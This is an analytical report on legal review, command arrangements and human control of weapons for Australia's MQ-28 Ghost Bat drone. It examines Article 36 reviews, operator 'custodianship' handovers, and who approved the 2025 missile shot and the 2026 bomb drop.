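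Australia also held expert meetings on legal review with other governments, in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. The 2023 meeting produced a list of 30 "elements of possible good practice", according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). Eight states attended the 2024 meeting, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, according to the official summary reproduced by barnoldlaw (2024), in *Weapons*. Australia reported on the first two meetings to the expert group in a working paper dated 23 August 2024, which is also in UNODA's records. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third meeting, which was mainly for governments to explain their own practice.

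These meetings are good evidence that Defence takes the procedure seriously and knows its weaknesses, but they do not show that anyone has applied it properly to a particular aircraft. Much of the public explanation of Australia's method comes from people who helped to develop it, such as Copeland and Sanders, so outsiders have had few independent assessments. The officials and academics at the first meeting named several problems that would arise with the Ghost Bat, including how much of a system to review, when a modification requires a new review, and how to account for the surroundings in which the software will work.

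### The aircraft, the missile or the combination

Lawyers could review the AIM-120 alone, the Ghost Bat alone, or the two together. The missile's warhead has the same effect whichever aircraft carries it, so an earlier review of the AIM-120 would still be useful. But putting the missile on an uncrewed aircraft can change who selects the target and what that person knows. It also changes the ground crew's work. In an Australian Department of Defence (2025) account, one crew member said the crew had needed new procedures to lift the missile onto the low aircraft, and that he was used to doing checks in the cockpit with a pilot.

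Buchan would have lawyers review everything that forms an "integral element" of the weapon. His example is Israel's Iron Dome, which detects a rocket, predicts where it will land, decides whether to intercept it and guides the interceptor. Because nothing interrupts that chain, he treats the whole system as one weapon. On an area patrol, the Ghost Bat's sensors, recognition software and missile would form a similar chain, and lawyers would have to review them together.

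In a designated attack the operator interrupts the chain, but the supporting equipment still needs review. Article 36 also covers "means of warfare", which Buchan takes to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli programs that suggest targets to human analysts, even though people make the final decisions. On this reasoning, an unarmed Ghost Bat that finds targets for a fighter and the software that combines sensor data for the operator's screen both need review. Buchan would exclude systems that aircraft use only for navigation. That exclusion is harder to apply to a Ghost Bat, whose software chose where to release the bomb.

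The aircraft's flexibility adds to the work of testing and legal review. Two weapons, three noses and two ways of choosing targets (by the operator or by the software) make twelve combinations. Lawyers can assess the common parts once and concentrate on the combinations that change how the system identifies a target. Sanders told the subcommittee that each capability in the targeting process needs independent assurance before forces rely on it. But a recognition program that works well with one sensor's data may do badly with another's, so testers and lawyers also have to examine the combination that a crew will use.

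### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. Buchan argues that a material change makes an existing weapon new, which fits Defence's commitment to review materially modified weapons. He says that a drone made lighter and more fuel-efficient needs no new review, but defensive software modified to attack an enemy's network does.

Buchan's test is sensible, but engineers could misapply it if they judged changes by their size. Lowering the confidence the software needs before it labels an aircraft hostile might mean editing one number in a file, yet it could change which aircraft the Ghost Bat attacks. The table applies the test to some possible changes. Defence has not published its own list, so the answers are inferences.

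| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fault in the landing-gear software | No | It does not affect an attack |
| Fitting a larger wing | Probably not | It mainly affects range, though longer missions could raise new questions |
| Using a new infrared sensor to identify targets | Yes | The sensor becomes part of how the system chooses or confirms a target |
| Retraining a program that recognises aircraft | Usually | The program may make new mistakes even if its overall score improves |
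| Lowering the confidence needed to call an aircraft hostile | Yes | The software may label more aircraft as targets |
| Allowing area patrols as well as designated attacks | Yes | The software takes over the choice of target |

Australia says it does more legal review than Buchan thinks the law requires. He rejects the idea that lawyers must review an AI-enabled weapon continuously, and cites Defence's guide as an example of the opposite view. The guide would extend reviews across the life of an autonomous weapon, including its time in service. Copeland describes a final "governance" stage in which the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful while forces use it in a conflict.

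If Defence carries this out, it would suit an aircraft whose software will keep changing. But lawyers can only assess changes they hear about, so engineers need a clear rule for when to tell them. The pressure to skip this step would be greatest in a war. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* warned that the speed of innovation at the front in Ukraine already strains American policy on weapons reviews. If the RAAF can write the aircraft's behaviours itself, its squadrons might want a new one within days. Defence has not said who would review it in that time, or whether the aircraft could fly armed during the review.

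Buchan believes a change in the law can also require a new review, even if the weapon has not changed. If the UN talks produce a protocol and Australia joins it, Defence would have to check the Ghost Bat against it.

### Software that depends on its surroundings

A traditional review considers a weapon's normal or expected use and leaves the commander to apply the targeting rules. That works fairly well for designated attacks, where a person can judge whether the target is military and whether civilians are at risk. On an area patrol the software makes part of that judgement, so the lawyers must assess how well it does this where the RAAF intends to use it. The UN expert group agreed in 2023 that reviews should consider a weapon's technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of target, according to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected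 Outcomes*.

In Copeland's functional review, reviewers identify the legal rules that govern each targeting function and set the standard that the software must meet. They then obtain performance data and test the software in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. A function may pass in some scenarios and fail in others. Reviewers also determine how much human control the weapon needs to be lawful.

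Suppose the software makes no mistakes in 3,000 simulated patrols over empty ocean but misidentifies an aircraft on three of 100 patrols beside a busy airline route. Its error rate is 3% near the airline route but only about 0.1% overall, which sounds acceptable and could lead a reviewer to approve patrols in both places. Separate error rates would let the reviewer approve patrols over empty ocean and prohibit them near airline routes.

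According to Sanders and Copeland's *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a main use of reviews is to restrict a weapon where it cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. Defence's guide allows a reviewer to find a weapon generally lawful subject to stated "employment considerations". Buchan suggests that reviewers who cannot get enough assurance about an AI system might limit it to defensive use or to stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. Australian lawyers could therefore require an operator to approve every Ghost Bat attack, even though Australia denies that the law of war generally requires this.

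Such a condition is useful only if it reaches the people who fly the missions. Buchan wants the reviewing authority to attach conditions to its approval, and the weapon's rules of engagement or operating procedures to include them, to help ensure that commanders comply with the law. Participants in the 2023 meeting similarly said that users and their legal advisers should know the conditions for which reviewers had assessed a weapon. That would also help them notice when the situation had changed too much for the review to be a reliable guide, for example because the enemy had started to disguise its aircraft.

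Machine learning makes the reviewers' task harder because they may not be able to tell from a good test score why the software succeeds. It might recognise bombers by their shape, or by some feature of the test range that happened to be present whenever a bomber appeared. Buchan notes that compliance without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". If a program keeps learning in service, it may also behave differently from the version reviewers tested. Defence could prevent this by freezing the program after review and treating each retrained version as an update. It has not said whether it does this for the Ghost Bat, or whether any of the aircraft's programs learn in service.

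### Whether any result is public

Defence has not published a legal review of the Ghost Bat, a summary of one, or the date of one. A review should exist if Defence has kept to its practice of reviewing weapons before it acquires them, since the government has already ordered nine Block 2 aircraft. It is unknown whether any such review covers the AIM-120, the guided bomb, or attacks on targets that the software selects.

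Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons to keep reviews secret, but notes that secrecy adds to doubts about whether they carry out reviews rigorously, or at all. Defence could remove much of that doubt without helping an enemy by stating when the review took place, which software version and weapons it covered, whether it included the functional step, and whether an operator must approve each attack. Britain released similar basic facts about the Protector's safety certificate, including its date, scope and holder.

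## Orders, rules of engagement and who commands the aircraft

Commanders would use orders to pass any conditions from a legal review to the people directing a Ghost Bat. Defence has published a good deal about how it authorises attacks in general, but much less about an aircraft whose controller can change mid-flight.

### From Cabinet to the crew

Australia relies on this chain for all its weapons. When states discussed explosive weapons in towns and cities, the Australian Government's *Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2019) recommended "robust targeting processes" under existing law. The Australian Defence Force's *Targeting* (2009), a doctrine manual, describes those processes. Doctrine is guidance without legal force, and a later edition may differ in detail, but the manual covers an attack all the way from ministers to aircrew:

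1. Ministers approve the deployment. They can also keep control of particular targets, because a commander needs national approval to attack a "sensitive" one. A target is sensitive if, for example, the likely harm to civilians passes a set threshold or the attack could cause political trouble.
2. The Chief of the Defence Force issues rules of engagement for the operation. Members must obey them as orders under the Defence Force Discipline Act, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Rules of Engagement FAQ*. The rules can be tighter than the law of war but never looser, and commanders can ask for amendments.
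3. The Chief can add a targeting directive. It lists the kinds of target that forces may attack, may attack only with special permission, or must leave alone. It also tells staff how to estimate harm to civilians and how much risk each commander may accept.
4. Legal officers advise. For a target planned in advance, one of them assesses whether the target, the weapon and the method of attack are lawful. Urgent targets get a shorter assessment.
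5. The Chief of Joint Operations directs a task force commander, who passes authority further down. For targets that appear during a battle, authority to attack goes to the control centre that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew.
6. The crew carries out the attack.

The chain can work quickly. On 20 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an RAAF F/A-18 Hornet escorting valuable aircraft was asked to strike a ground target instead. Air planning staff decided how urgent the task was and assessed the risk to civilians. The commander of the Australian air task group checked the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, then approved it. The process took less than 30 minutes. It is a good example of what Australia means by a system of control, because several people made real decisions about the attack before the pilot released the bomb.

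Crews get less legal advice on some other missions. For air interdiction (attacking enemy forces before they can join the fight), legal officers brief crews beforehand but do not advise on the specific targets the crews then attack. Air combat leaves even less time, so it presumably works in much the same way. Legal officers also help write the "knee-pad" cards that aircrew carry, which summarise the law and policy for the mission and which the pilot applies to whatever appears on the radar.

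A Ghost Bat has no pilot to carry the card, so its contents have to reach the operator, the software or both.

### Who fills each role for a Ghost Bat

The manual divides an attack on a target that appears unexpectedly into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. At the "target" step, a tactical commander approves a recommendation to attack. At the "engage" step, the order goes to the operator of the chosen weapon, and the unit making the attack must receive and understand it.

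This fits a designated attack fairly well. An operator aboard an E-7A can receive the order, understand it and command the Ghost Bat to carry it out. On an area patrol, the software would choose the target, so nobody would receive and understand an order to attack that aircraft. A commander would have earlier approved a class of targets, and the operator might learn of the software's choice only as the attack began.

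The manual does not clearly forbid this. It says that when the system that detects a target can also attack it, the later steps may not need lengthy approval. The manual appeared twelve years before the Ghost Bat flew, so this passage was probably meant for crewed aircraft, but an officer could read it as permission for an uncrewed one. The rules of engagement could remove the ambiguity with a binding order that a person must approve each target.

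| Role | In a crewed fighter | In a Ghost Bat | Public evidence for the Ghost Bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to deploy | Ministers | Ministers | No deployment to a conflict announced |
| Set the rules of engagement | Chief of the Defence Force | Chief of the Defence Force | None released |
| Approve the attack | A commander, or the pilot under the rules | Probably someone aboard the E-7A | An E-7A authorised the December 2025 shot |
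| Direct the tactics | Flight leader or radar controller | The operator, perhaps advised by a fighter crew | One E-7A operator did this in 2025 |
| Fly the aircraft | Pilot | Software, supervised by an operator | An RAAF officer supervised flights in 2024 |
| Take a last look at the target | Pilot | The operator, if the display and the time allow | Not described |

The top two rows need little change for an uncrewed aircraft, but the pilot's work is split between software and people in different places. Most of the uncertainty about command comes from that split.

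### The first RAAF operator and the E-7A demonstration

Boeing (2024) announced on 21 August that Wing Commander Phil Parsons had become the first person from outside the company to operate the aircraft. He had finished Boeing's training on 13 June and qualified as a launch and recovery operator, the person who oversees ground preparation, take-off and landing. According to *RAAF takes control of Ghost Bat for first time* (Kuper, 2024), he had the aircraft climb, descend, speed up and slow down, and monitored it as it flew to set points.

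This showed that an RAAF officer could supervise the flying, but the course did not involve choosing a target or using a weapon, and the RAAF was still relying on Boeing, the manufacturer, for training. Parsons was also unusually experienced, having flown F-111 bombers and Super Hornets and spent a decade on remotely piloted aircraft. His success is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary operator would learn the job.

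By March 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) had described two jobs in the ground control station. A launch and recovery operator launches and lands the aircraft, and a mission execution operator directs it in between. Defence said airborne crews could also control it.

In June 2025 Boeing announced the first demonstration of that kind of control (Boeing, 2025). In the trial at Woomera, one E-7A operator directed two real Ghost Bats and a simulated one on a mission against an airborne target. The three practised flying ahead of crewed aircraft and protecting them. According to *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* (Trevithick, 2025), Boeing, Australian defence scientists and the US Air Force's research laboratory wrote the software together.

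Some coverage made the demonstration sound more lethal than it was. Kadidal's report was headlined *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*, but Defence and Boeing described only a mission against a target, and the first live missile shot came six months later.

The demonstration is good evidence that tactical direction can move from the ground to an E-7A and that one person can give tasks to several aircraft, though the workload in a real fight is a separate problem. It is weaker evidence about command, because the public accounts do not list the operator's commands or identify who would have approved a shot. Boeing's Ferguson called the trial "a critical first step" towards building partners' software and communications into the E-7A itself, which suggests that the control equipment was not yet standard on the aircraft. The RAAF was also still working out where the Ghost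 Bat would fit in its force, a decision that would help determine whose orders its operators follow.

### What custodianship means

Boeing calls an operator's responsibility for a Ghost Bat in flight "custodianship". In its account of the December 2025 missile test, an E-7A operator took custodianship once the Ghost Bat was airborne, "ensuring safety and engagement oversight". Safety means keeping the aircraft clear of other traffic and inside its permitted area, while engagement oversight is the separate duty of supervising the attack.

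In 2024, Ferguson described the normal sequence. A launch and recovery operator oversees take-off, then hands the Ghost Bat to the crew of an E-7A, F-35A or F/A-18F, who assign its tasks. After the mission, the crew hands it back for landing. *The MQ-28 Ghost Bat Is Now Flying in the U.S* (The Aviationist, May 2026) still quoted his description of the hand-back.

Operators in the ground station have supervised flights for years, and E-7A operators took control in both the June and December 2025 tests. Ferguson also described a fighter crew taking custodianship, but neither test included this. According to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025), a Super Hornet flew off the Ghost Bat's wing in the December test, and its crew tracked the target while the E-7A kept custodianship. The Australian Department of Defence described the Ghost Bat as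 a loyal wingman to the E-7A, although it was flying in formation with the fighter.

Dividing authority in this way makes practical sense. The operator near the runway can deal with a landing problem better than someone hundreds of kilometres away. The E-7A's crew has the widest view of the battle, while the fighter's crew may have the best sensor data on one target. The authority to fire depends on the rules of engagement and may belong to an officer senior to all of them. Crewed fighter operations already divide some of these jobs. A pilot can take directions from a radar controller and need a commander's permission to shoot, but the pilot can notice when the instructions conflict.

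Chief of Air Force Stephen Chappell's account of the missile test suggests that custodianship alone does not include authority to fire. As Defense-Aerospace (2025) reported it, the E-7A held custodianship and the target information went through it, and then "command authorities were passed" for the Ghost Bat to engage and fire. Boeing said the authorisation came from the E-7A, which carries several people, so either the custodian or a more senior crew member may have given it. Defense-Aerospace also reported that Boeing and the government had not released the full control scheme or details of the data links.

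The division can also make the doctrine on delegation hard to apply. Under the 2009 manual, authority to attack goes to whoever has both the best information and direct communication with the crew of the weapon. For a Ghost Bat, the Super Hornet crew might have the best information while the E-7A has the link. The E-7A operator would then be acting on the Super Hornet crew's description of the target. Controllers do this routinely, but the approval depends on the description being accurate, so the operator needs a way to question it.

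### What a human wingman adds

The name "loyal wingman" compares the aircraft to the second pilot in a pair of fighters. When a flight leader orders a human wingman to attack an aircraft, the wingman has a legal duty to follow the rules of engagement, refuse a clearly unlawful order, and break off if the target turns out to be an airliner. The Australian manual states that everyone who plans or carries out an attack has personal legal responsibilities, and a court can punish a pilot who ignores them.

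The Ghost Bat has no such duties. Its software might reject a command that breaks a programmed limit, but only in cases its engineers foresaw. Nobody can discipline the aircraft. The duties that a human wingman would share therefore fall entirely on the people who direct the aircraft and authorise its weapons.

A flight leader can order a human wingman to attack on fairly limited information, because the wingman will look at the target too. An operator who sends a Ghost Bat against the same target should want roughly as much information as a pilot needs before firing a missile, because there may be no second look. A second look can also fail. In 1994, two F-15 pilots both flew past two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and still shot them down by mistake. Even so, a human wingman is an extra chance to catch an error, and the chain of control has to replace that chance somehow.

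Self-defence also works differently for an uncrewed aircraft. The Royal Australian Navy's *Taking the First Hit* explains that an individual Australian service member can respond to an imminent threat to life regardless of the rules of engagement, but that those rules can limit or cancel the right to defend a unit, such as a warship. Unlike a crewed wingman, a Ghost Bat has nobody aboard whose life is at risk, so the rules of engagement presumably have to allow it to shoot back to save itself from an incoming missile.

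The harder case is a Ghost Bat protecting an E-7A, where the threatened crew could ask it to fire. If the software instead decided on its own that another aircraft was hostile and fired, that would be an autonomous attack, even though its purpose was defensive. Defence has not said whether it would allow this.

### A handover in the middle of an attack

Suppose a Ghost Bat is patrolling over the sea, with an operator aboard an E-7A as its custodian. Boeing's 2024 description allows for a handover to a Super Hornet crew. The times below are invented.

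| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The E-7A operator identifies a radar track as an enemy bomber. A commander aboard approves the attack, and the Ghost Bat turns to intercept. |
| 10:01 | Enemy fighters approach, and the E-7A has to withdraw. The operator offers custodianship to a nearby Super Hornet crew. |
| 10:02 | The Super Hornet crew accepts. Its display marks the track as hostile and approved. |
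| 10:03 | The E-7A receives a report that the track may be a neutral transport aircraft. |
| 10:04 | The Ghost Bat reaches its firing position. |

At 10:03 the E-7A's crew knows about the problem but can no longer command the Ghost Bat, and the crew now in command is unaware of it. A radio call would fix this in seconds, provided both crews know whose job it is to make it. The E-7A's crew is busy escaping and may regard the Ghost Bat as someone else's aircraft.

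If the MQ-28 fires and the transport is neutral, responsibility is hard to assign. The commander who approved the attack can say the decision was reasonable on the information available at 10:00, the standard Australia applies to commanders. The E-7A operator can say custodianship had passed, and the Super Hornet crew can say it inherited an approved target and had two minutes to deal with it. All three may be honest, and an investigator might find that nobody had decided to fire at 10:04.

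The 2009 manual encourages commanders to prepare to hand a task quickly to a unit that is better able to attack. In such a handover, a new crew brings its own aircraft and examines the target with its own sensors, whereas with custodianship the same armed aircraft keeps flying towards the same target while the people responsible for it change.

Under the manual, if sensors lose track of a target, the crew will probably have to confirm its identity and position again. Defence could treat a change of custodian the same way, so that any approval lapses until the new operator has checked the target and renewed the approval. Alternatively, it could forbid handovers during an attack except in an emergency. In two-seat aircraft, one pilot says they are handing over control and the other confirms it, so that both know who is flying. A Ghost Bat handover needs at least that, along with a record of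 who held custodianship and which approvals were in force. The manual calls for keeping cockpit or weapon video after operations, but video alone would not show who was responsible at 10:04.

The handover would be more difficult if the new custodian were American. Australia keeps national command of its forces in a coalition, and its government must agree to the targeting guidance when another country directs them. In 2003 Australian targeting and legal officers helped keep Australian units within their own rules of engagement while US commanders had operational control. Australian pilots knew those rules and could decline a task. The Ghost Bat has no pilot aboard to do so, and a US custodian would not be subject to Australian military discipline. The United States has also not ratified Additional Protocol I, although it accepts many of its targeting rules. Australia would have to put its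 limits in the software or in an agreement between the two forces. This is a practical question because Americans led the Ghost Bat flights at Valiant Shield in 2026.

### Which rules are public

Besides the targeting manual, the public can read the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), its senior doctrine on command, and the Royal Australian Air Force's *Operations Law for RAAF Commanders* (2021), which has sections on rules of engagement and on intercepting aircraft in peace and war. These publications are general, and rules specific to the MQ-28 are much harder to find.

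| Subject | Published for Australian forces generally | Published for the Ghost Bat |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Who issues them, and that members must obey them; contents secret | Nothing |
| Targeting | The 2009 manual; the strategic policy behind it is classified | Nothing on whether an approval covers one target or a whole area |
| Legal advice | The tasks of legal officers at each level of command | Nothing on who briefs the operator or checks the software's settings |
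| Operators | General training in the rules of engagement | The names of two ground-station jobs, but no qualification standard |
| Custodianship | Not a general term | An outline of who takes over and when, but no definition or handover procedure |
| Foreign operators | Australia retains national command | Nothing on whether a foreign crew may be custodian |

Some of these gaps are reasonable, because the aircraft is not yet in service and the RAAF may not have finished writing its procedures. Defence could state publicly that one named person is responsible for each Ghost Bat at any moment, and whether a weapon approval remains valid after a handover. Such a custodianship rule would be a small example of the policy connecting principle to practice that Sanders, in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), found generally missing.

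## What people decided in the missile and bomb tests

Boeing and the RAAF have publicised two weapon releases by a Ghost Bat, a missile shot in Australia and a bomb drop in California. Both were designated attacks. People chose the target beforehand and a person approved the release, while software flew the aircraft. Boeing's statements are the best evidence of who did what, because Defence has published less and several press reports contradict Boeing's account.

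### The missile shot at Woomera

The missile test took place on 8 December 2025 over the Woomera Range Complex in South Australia, as part of a series called Trial Kareela 25-4. The RAAF led it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. The target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet drone.

In Boeing's account of the test, an E-7A, an F/A-18F Super Hornet and the Ghost Bat took off from separate places. An E-7A operator then took custodianship of the Ghost Bat, meaning responsibility for it in flight. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat and supplied the sensor coverage. Once the Super Hornet had identified and tracked the Phoenix, all three aircraft shared the targeting data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and destroyed the target with an AIM-120.

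TWZ's early article *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* did not establish which aircraft had found the target. It suggested that the E-7A or the Super Hornet might have supplied the data, and noted that photographs from the trial did not show an infrared search sensor on the Ghost Bat. Boeing said in its release of 9 December 2025 that the Super Hornet had acquired the target, and repeated this in February 2026.

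The Super Hornet's crew therefore had the job that matters most in a real air battle, identifying a distant aircraft, but this target's identity was never in doubt. Range staff had prepared the Phoenix for launch, and everyone involved presumably knew roughly where it would be. The crew showed that they could find and track the target and pass on its position, but they did not have to decide whether it was an enemy fighter, a friendly one or an airliner.

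### The four commands

Boeing gave more detail at the Singapore Airshow two months later. People sent the Ghost Bat only four major commands, according to TWZ:

1. Take off.
2. Fly an orbit as a defensive patrol, ready to meet approaching aircraft.
3. Leave the patrol and intercept the target.
4. Arm the weapon, and release the missile once within firing parameters.

Boeing said that the Ghost Bat did everything else autonomously. Vasile reported that the E-7A's crew controlled it during the test, but the first command probably came from the ground, since Boeing said that the E-7A took custodianship only once the Ghost Bat was airborne.

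The take-off command put an armed aircraft in the air but determined little else about the attack. The second command set up the patrol. Boeing has not said whether the E-7A operator chose where the aircraft would wait during the flight or a planner loaded the location beforehand.

With the third command, a person ordered the Ghost Bat to intercept a particular aircraft, and the software worked out the course, speed and meeting point. Air forces often intercept aircraft only to look at them or escort them away, so an order to intercept is not yet an order to attack. Separating the two commands gave the people in the E-7A time to stop before they committed to a shot.

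The fourth command is the most important one for human control. "Firing parameters" are the conditions, such as range, height and angle, in which a missile has a good chance of reaching its target. The command was therefore conditional, in that a person ordered the shot and the software determined when those conditions existed.

How much this left to the software depends on when the command arrived. In Boeing's December account, the Ghost Bat adjusted its position and then received authorisation. If it was already close to a firing position, the missile may have left the aircraft within seconds. If the command came earlier, the delay could have been much longer. For example, if two jets were flying towards each other at 250 metres a second each and the operator gave the order when they were 30 kilometres outside firing range, the software would launch after a minute, by which time the target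 would have flown 15 kilometres. If they were only five kilometres outside firing range, the delay would be ten seconds.

Neither delay would be unusual for a crewed fighter, whose pilot also waits for a good shot after receiving clearance. But the pilot keeps watching the target in the meantime, which the E-7A operator or another crew has to do for a Ghost Bat. Boeing has not said how long the delay in the test lasted or whether anyone could have cancelled the shot during it.

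The number of commands is a poor measure of human control. It leaves out the Super Hornet crew's identification of the target, which the whole attack depended on, because that was not a command to the Ghost Bat. It also doesn't show what "everything else" covered. Four commands could leave people many decisions or very few, depending on what each one contains. If the third command had been "attack any hostile aircraft that enters this area", the total would still have been small, but the software would have chosen the target.

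### Approval or only a veto

Some secondary accounts describe the missile test as if people only watched it. Aviation News' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Marks Breakthrough With First Autonomous Air-to-Air Engagement* (2025) called it a "fully autonomous mission". Robotics Press' *Deep Signal* went further, reporting that the software classified the threat and authorised the attack itself, and that a human could override the aircraft "but did not initiate the shot".

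The difference matters most when a distracted operator does nothing. An aircraft that needs approval then does not fire, while one subject only to a veto attacks.

Boeing states explicitly that the Ghost Bat "received authorization from the E-7A" before it engaged, and the February account adds a specific command to arm the weapon and release the missile. According to TWZ's summary of the briefing, the E-7A also "authorized" the target. The Australian Department of Defence did not say who authorised the shot in its account of the test. But Air Marshal Chappell's remark that command authorities were passed before the Ghost Bat fired is consistent with Boeing's description and not with a veto.

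The veto account is therefore wrong about the test as a whole, but partly right about the interval between the fourth command and the launch, when people could at most have cancelled a shot that a person had already ordered. Nobody has released the radio or data log that would show the exact sequence, but Boeing's and Chappell's statements are still much better evidence than a newsletter's paraphrase of them.

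Other details in the press also need correcting:

- In February 2026, Army Recognition, a defence news site, reported that the Super Hornet had fired the missile and that the Ghost Bat had served as a forward sensor. Boeing and Defence both say that the Ghost Bat fired it, and a Defence technician described loading the missile onto the aircraft. The same outlet had reported in December, in *Australian Ghost Bat drone fires AIM-120 missile in first collaborative combat aircraft*, that the Ghost Bat launched it.
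- TWZ described the aircraft that fired as a Block 2, but no Block 2 had flown by then.
- Meier, in *Australia’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Conducts First Autonomous Air-to-Air Missile Shot*, wrote that the E-7A operator held authority over the engagement throughout. That may be correct, but Boeing did not identify the crew member who gave the authorisation.

The Super Hornet error matters most for judging human control. If a pilot had fired the missile, the test would have been an ordinary fighter shot with an uncrewed aircraft nearby and would have provided no evidence about how people control a Ghost Bat's weapons.

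### The bomb drop at Point Mugu

The second test was a drop of a GBU-39/B, a small guided glide bomb, over the US Navy's range at Point Mugu in California. Boeing announced it on 1 December 2026. Portal Obronny, a Polish defence site, gave that as the date of the test, but Boeing has not disclosed the date. The file name of Boeing's photograph of the drop includes the digits 110426, which could mean 4 November 2026 in American order or 11 April 2026 in Australian order. Either date would fit Boeing's statement that the test came less than a year after the missile shot.

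The Ghost Bat took off by itself, flew to a position from which it could release the bomb at a distance, and tried to limit its exposure to simulated threats. Newdick and Rogoway reported that a Super Hornet accompanied it on departure as a safety chase aircraft, whose crew watches for problems, and that the Ghost Bat landed autonomously. They also reported that the operator approved the attack after the Ghost Bat reached its release position. If that sequence is exact, the approval came closer to the release than a conditional order given during an intercept would have.

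Boeing's release, which Australian Defence Magazine printed, attributes the authorisation to "a Boeing operator at the Ground Control Station". The phrase most naturally means a company employee, and nothing in the release suggests that a serviceman gave the final approval. Some shorter reports mention only an operator, whom readers could easily take for an RAAF officer. The RAAF and the US Navy took part in the test, and either may have approved the plan beforehand, but Boeing did not describe their role.

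The operator's identity limits what the bomb test can show about Australia's system of control, although it is normal for a manufacturer's staff to release weapons during development, and a company operator may know the aircraft better than anyone in the air force. An RAAF member who approves a shot acts under rules of engagement and can face military discipline for breaking them, whereas a Boeing employee on a test range follows a test plan, the range's safety rules and the company's instructions. The drop is therefore evidence that the aircraft can wait for a person's approval before releasing a bomb, but not that the military chain of command works. The missile test is stronger on that point because the approval came from an RAAF aircraft.

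Boeing also did not confirm a hit. Its press release states that the aircraft "successfully employed" the weapon against a designated ground target, which describes the drop but not where the bomb landed. UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*, relaying Defense News, noted that the company had not said whether the bomb hit. New Atlas reported that the bomb fell "on target", but cited only Boeing. Boursorama's French summary, *Boeing réussit le premier essai de frappe air-sol de son drone MQ-28*, also went beyond the press release by saying that the aircraft reached the target. The bomb may well have hit, since the GBU-39/B is accurate and mature, but the public evidence does not establish this.

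Whether the bomb hit its target matters for human control as well as accuracy. Australia and the Red Cross both describe control partly in terms of a weapon's effects, so an operator who approves an attack on one building has limited control if the bomb lands on another. The GBU-39/B steers to a set of coordinates by satellite and inertial navigation, and it has no sensor that could recognise the target or detect a bus stopped beside it. The decisive choice in such an attack is therefore the choice of coordinates. Boeing has not disclosed who supplied them, whether the operator checked them against an image of the target, or what kind of object the target was.

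The bomb in Boeing's video was inert, with no live explosive. This was a sensible precaution for a first drop and makes no difference to whether the aircraft obeyed the operator. However, nobody had to estimate how a blast would affect the surroundings, which would be one of the main judgements in a real strike.

Boeing also said the drop further validated the aircraft's ability to attack by day and night and in bad weather. A single drop could not have tested all those conditions, so the claim describes what Boeing expects the system to do, although UNN's *Boeing’s unmanned fighter has learned to drop the aerial bombs* repeated it as a test result.

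### Who made each decision

The table breaks each attack into separate decisions. Where Boeing and Defence have not said who made a decision, it gives the most likely answer and marks it as an inference.

| Decision | Missile test, December 2025 | Bomb test, announced December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Test planners, before take-off (inferred) | Test planners (inferred from "designated") |
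| Find and track it | Super Hornet crew, with their aircraft's sensors | Undisclosed; perhaps unnecessary, if the team already had the coordinates |
| Identify it | Super Hornet crew, who knew what to expect | Undisclosed |
| Position the aircraft | Ghost Bat's software, after an order to intercept | Ghost Bat's software |
| Approve the attack | Someone aboard the E-7A | A Boeing operator in the ground station |
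| Time the release | Ghost Bat's software, once within firing parameters | Undisclosed, but after the approval |
| Steer the weapon | The missile, perhaps with updates from an aircraft | The bomb's own guidance |
| Report the result | Boeing and Defence: target destroyed | Boeing did not say |

People decided whom or what to attack in the missile test, and almost certainly in the bomb test too. The software determined how to attack and, at least in the missile test, exactly when. This division is reasonable and close to the one between a commander and a guided missile. By the usual definition, the Ghost Bat was not an autonomous weapon system in the missile test, because it did not select its target.

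The table shows much less about the quality of the approvals. Boeing has not disclosed whether the E-7A operator had followed the Super Hornet's track of the target for several minutes and could ask the jet's crew about it, or whether the operator in California had a clear image of the target or only a message that the aircraft was ready. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether either approval met the standard of meaningful human control.

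### The criticism that the aircraft did too little by itself

In its missile announcement, Boeing claimed a "force integrated air-to-air autonomous weapon engagement" and "end-to-end combat capabilities". In *Boeing Australia’s MQ-28 Test Raises Key Autonomy Questions*, published by the Turkish defence outlet TurDef, Özgür Ekşi called the announcement a public relations event. He argued that the Ghost Bat had never publicly shown a working air-to-air radar, that it probably relied on a crewed aircraft's data, and that following such data contradicted the claim of autonomy. He also complained that Boeing's video showed staff congratulating one another but not the missile hitting the target.

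The doubt about the hit is the weakest part of TurDef's criticism. Defence and Boeing both stated that the missile destroyed the Phoenix, and a false claim would have been risky in a trial that involved the US Navy, the US Air Force and the missile's manufacturer. Video would have been better evidence, but the official statements are specific. TurDef also compared the test with one by the Kızılelma, a rival Turkish uncrewed jet that had shot down a target drone shortly before.

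The criticism that the Ghost Bat depended on other aircraft is much stronger. Boeing's release confirms that another aircraft identified and tracked the target, though it was the Super Hornet and not the E-7A that Ekşi had suspected. The Aviationist (2025) reached a similar view without the hostility. Before the test, it predicted an "elementary" demonstration in which one aircraft found the target and another released the weapon. Afterward, it judged that the Ghost Bat had acted as a weapons release platform that used data from the two crewed aircraft.

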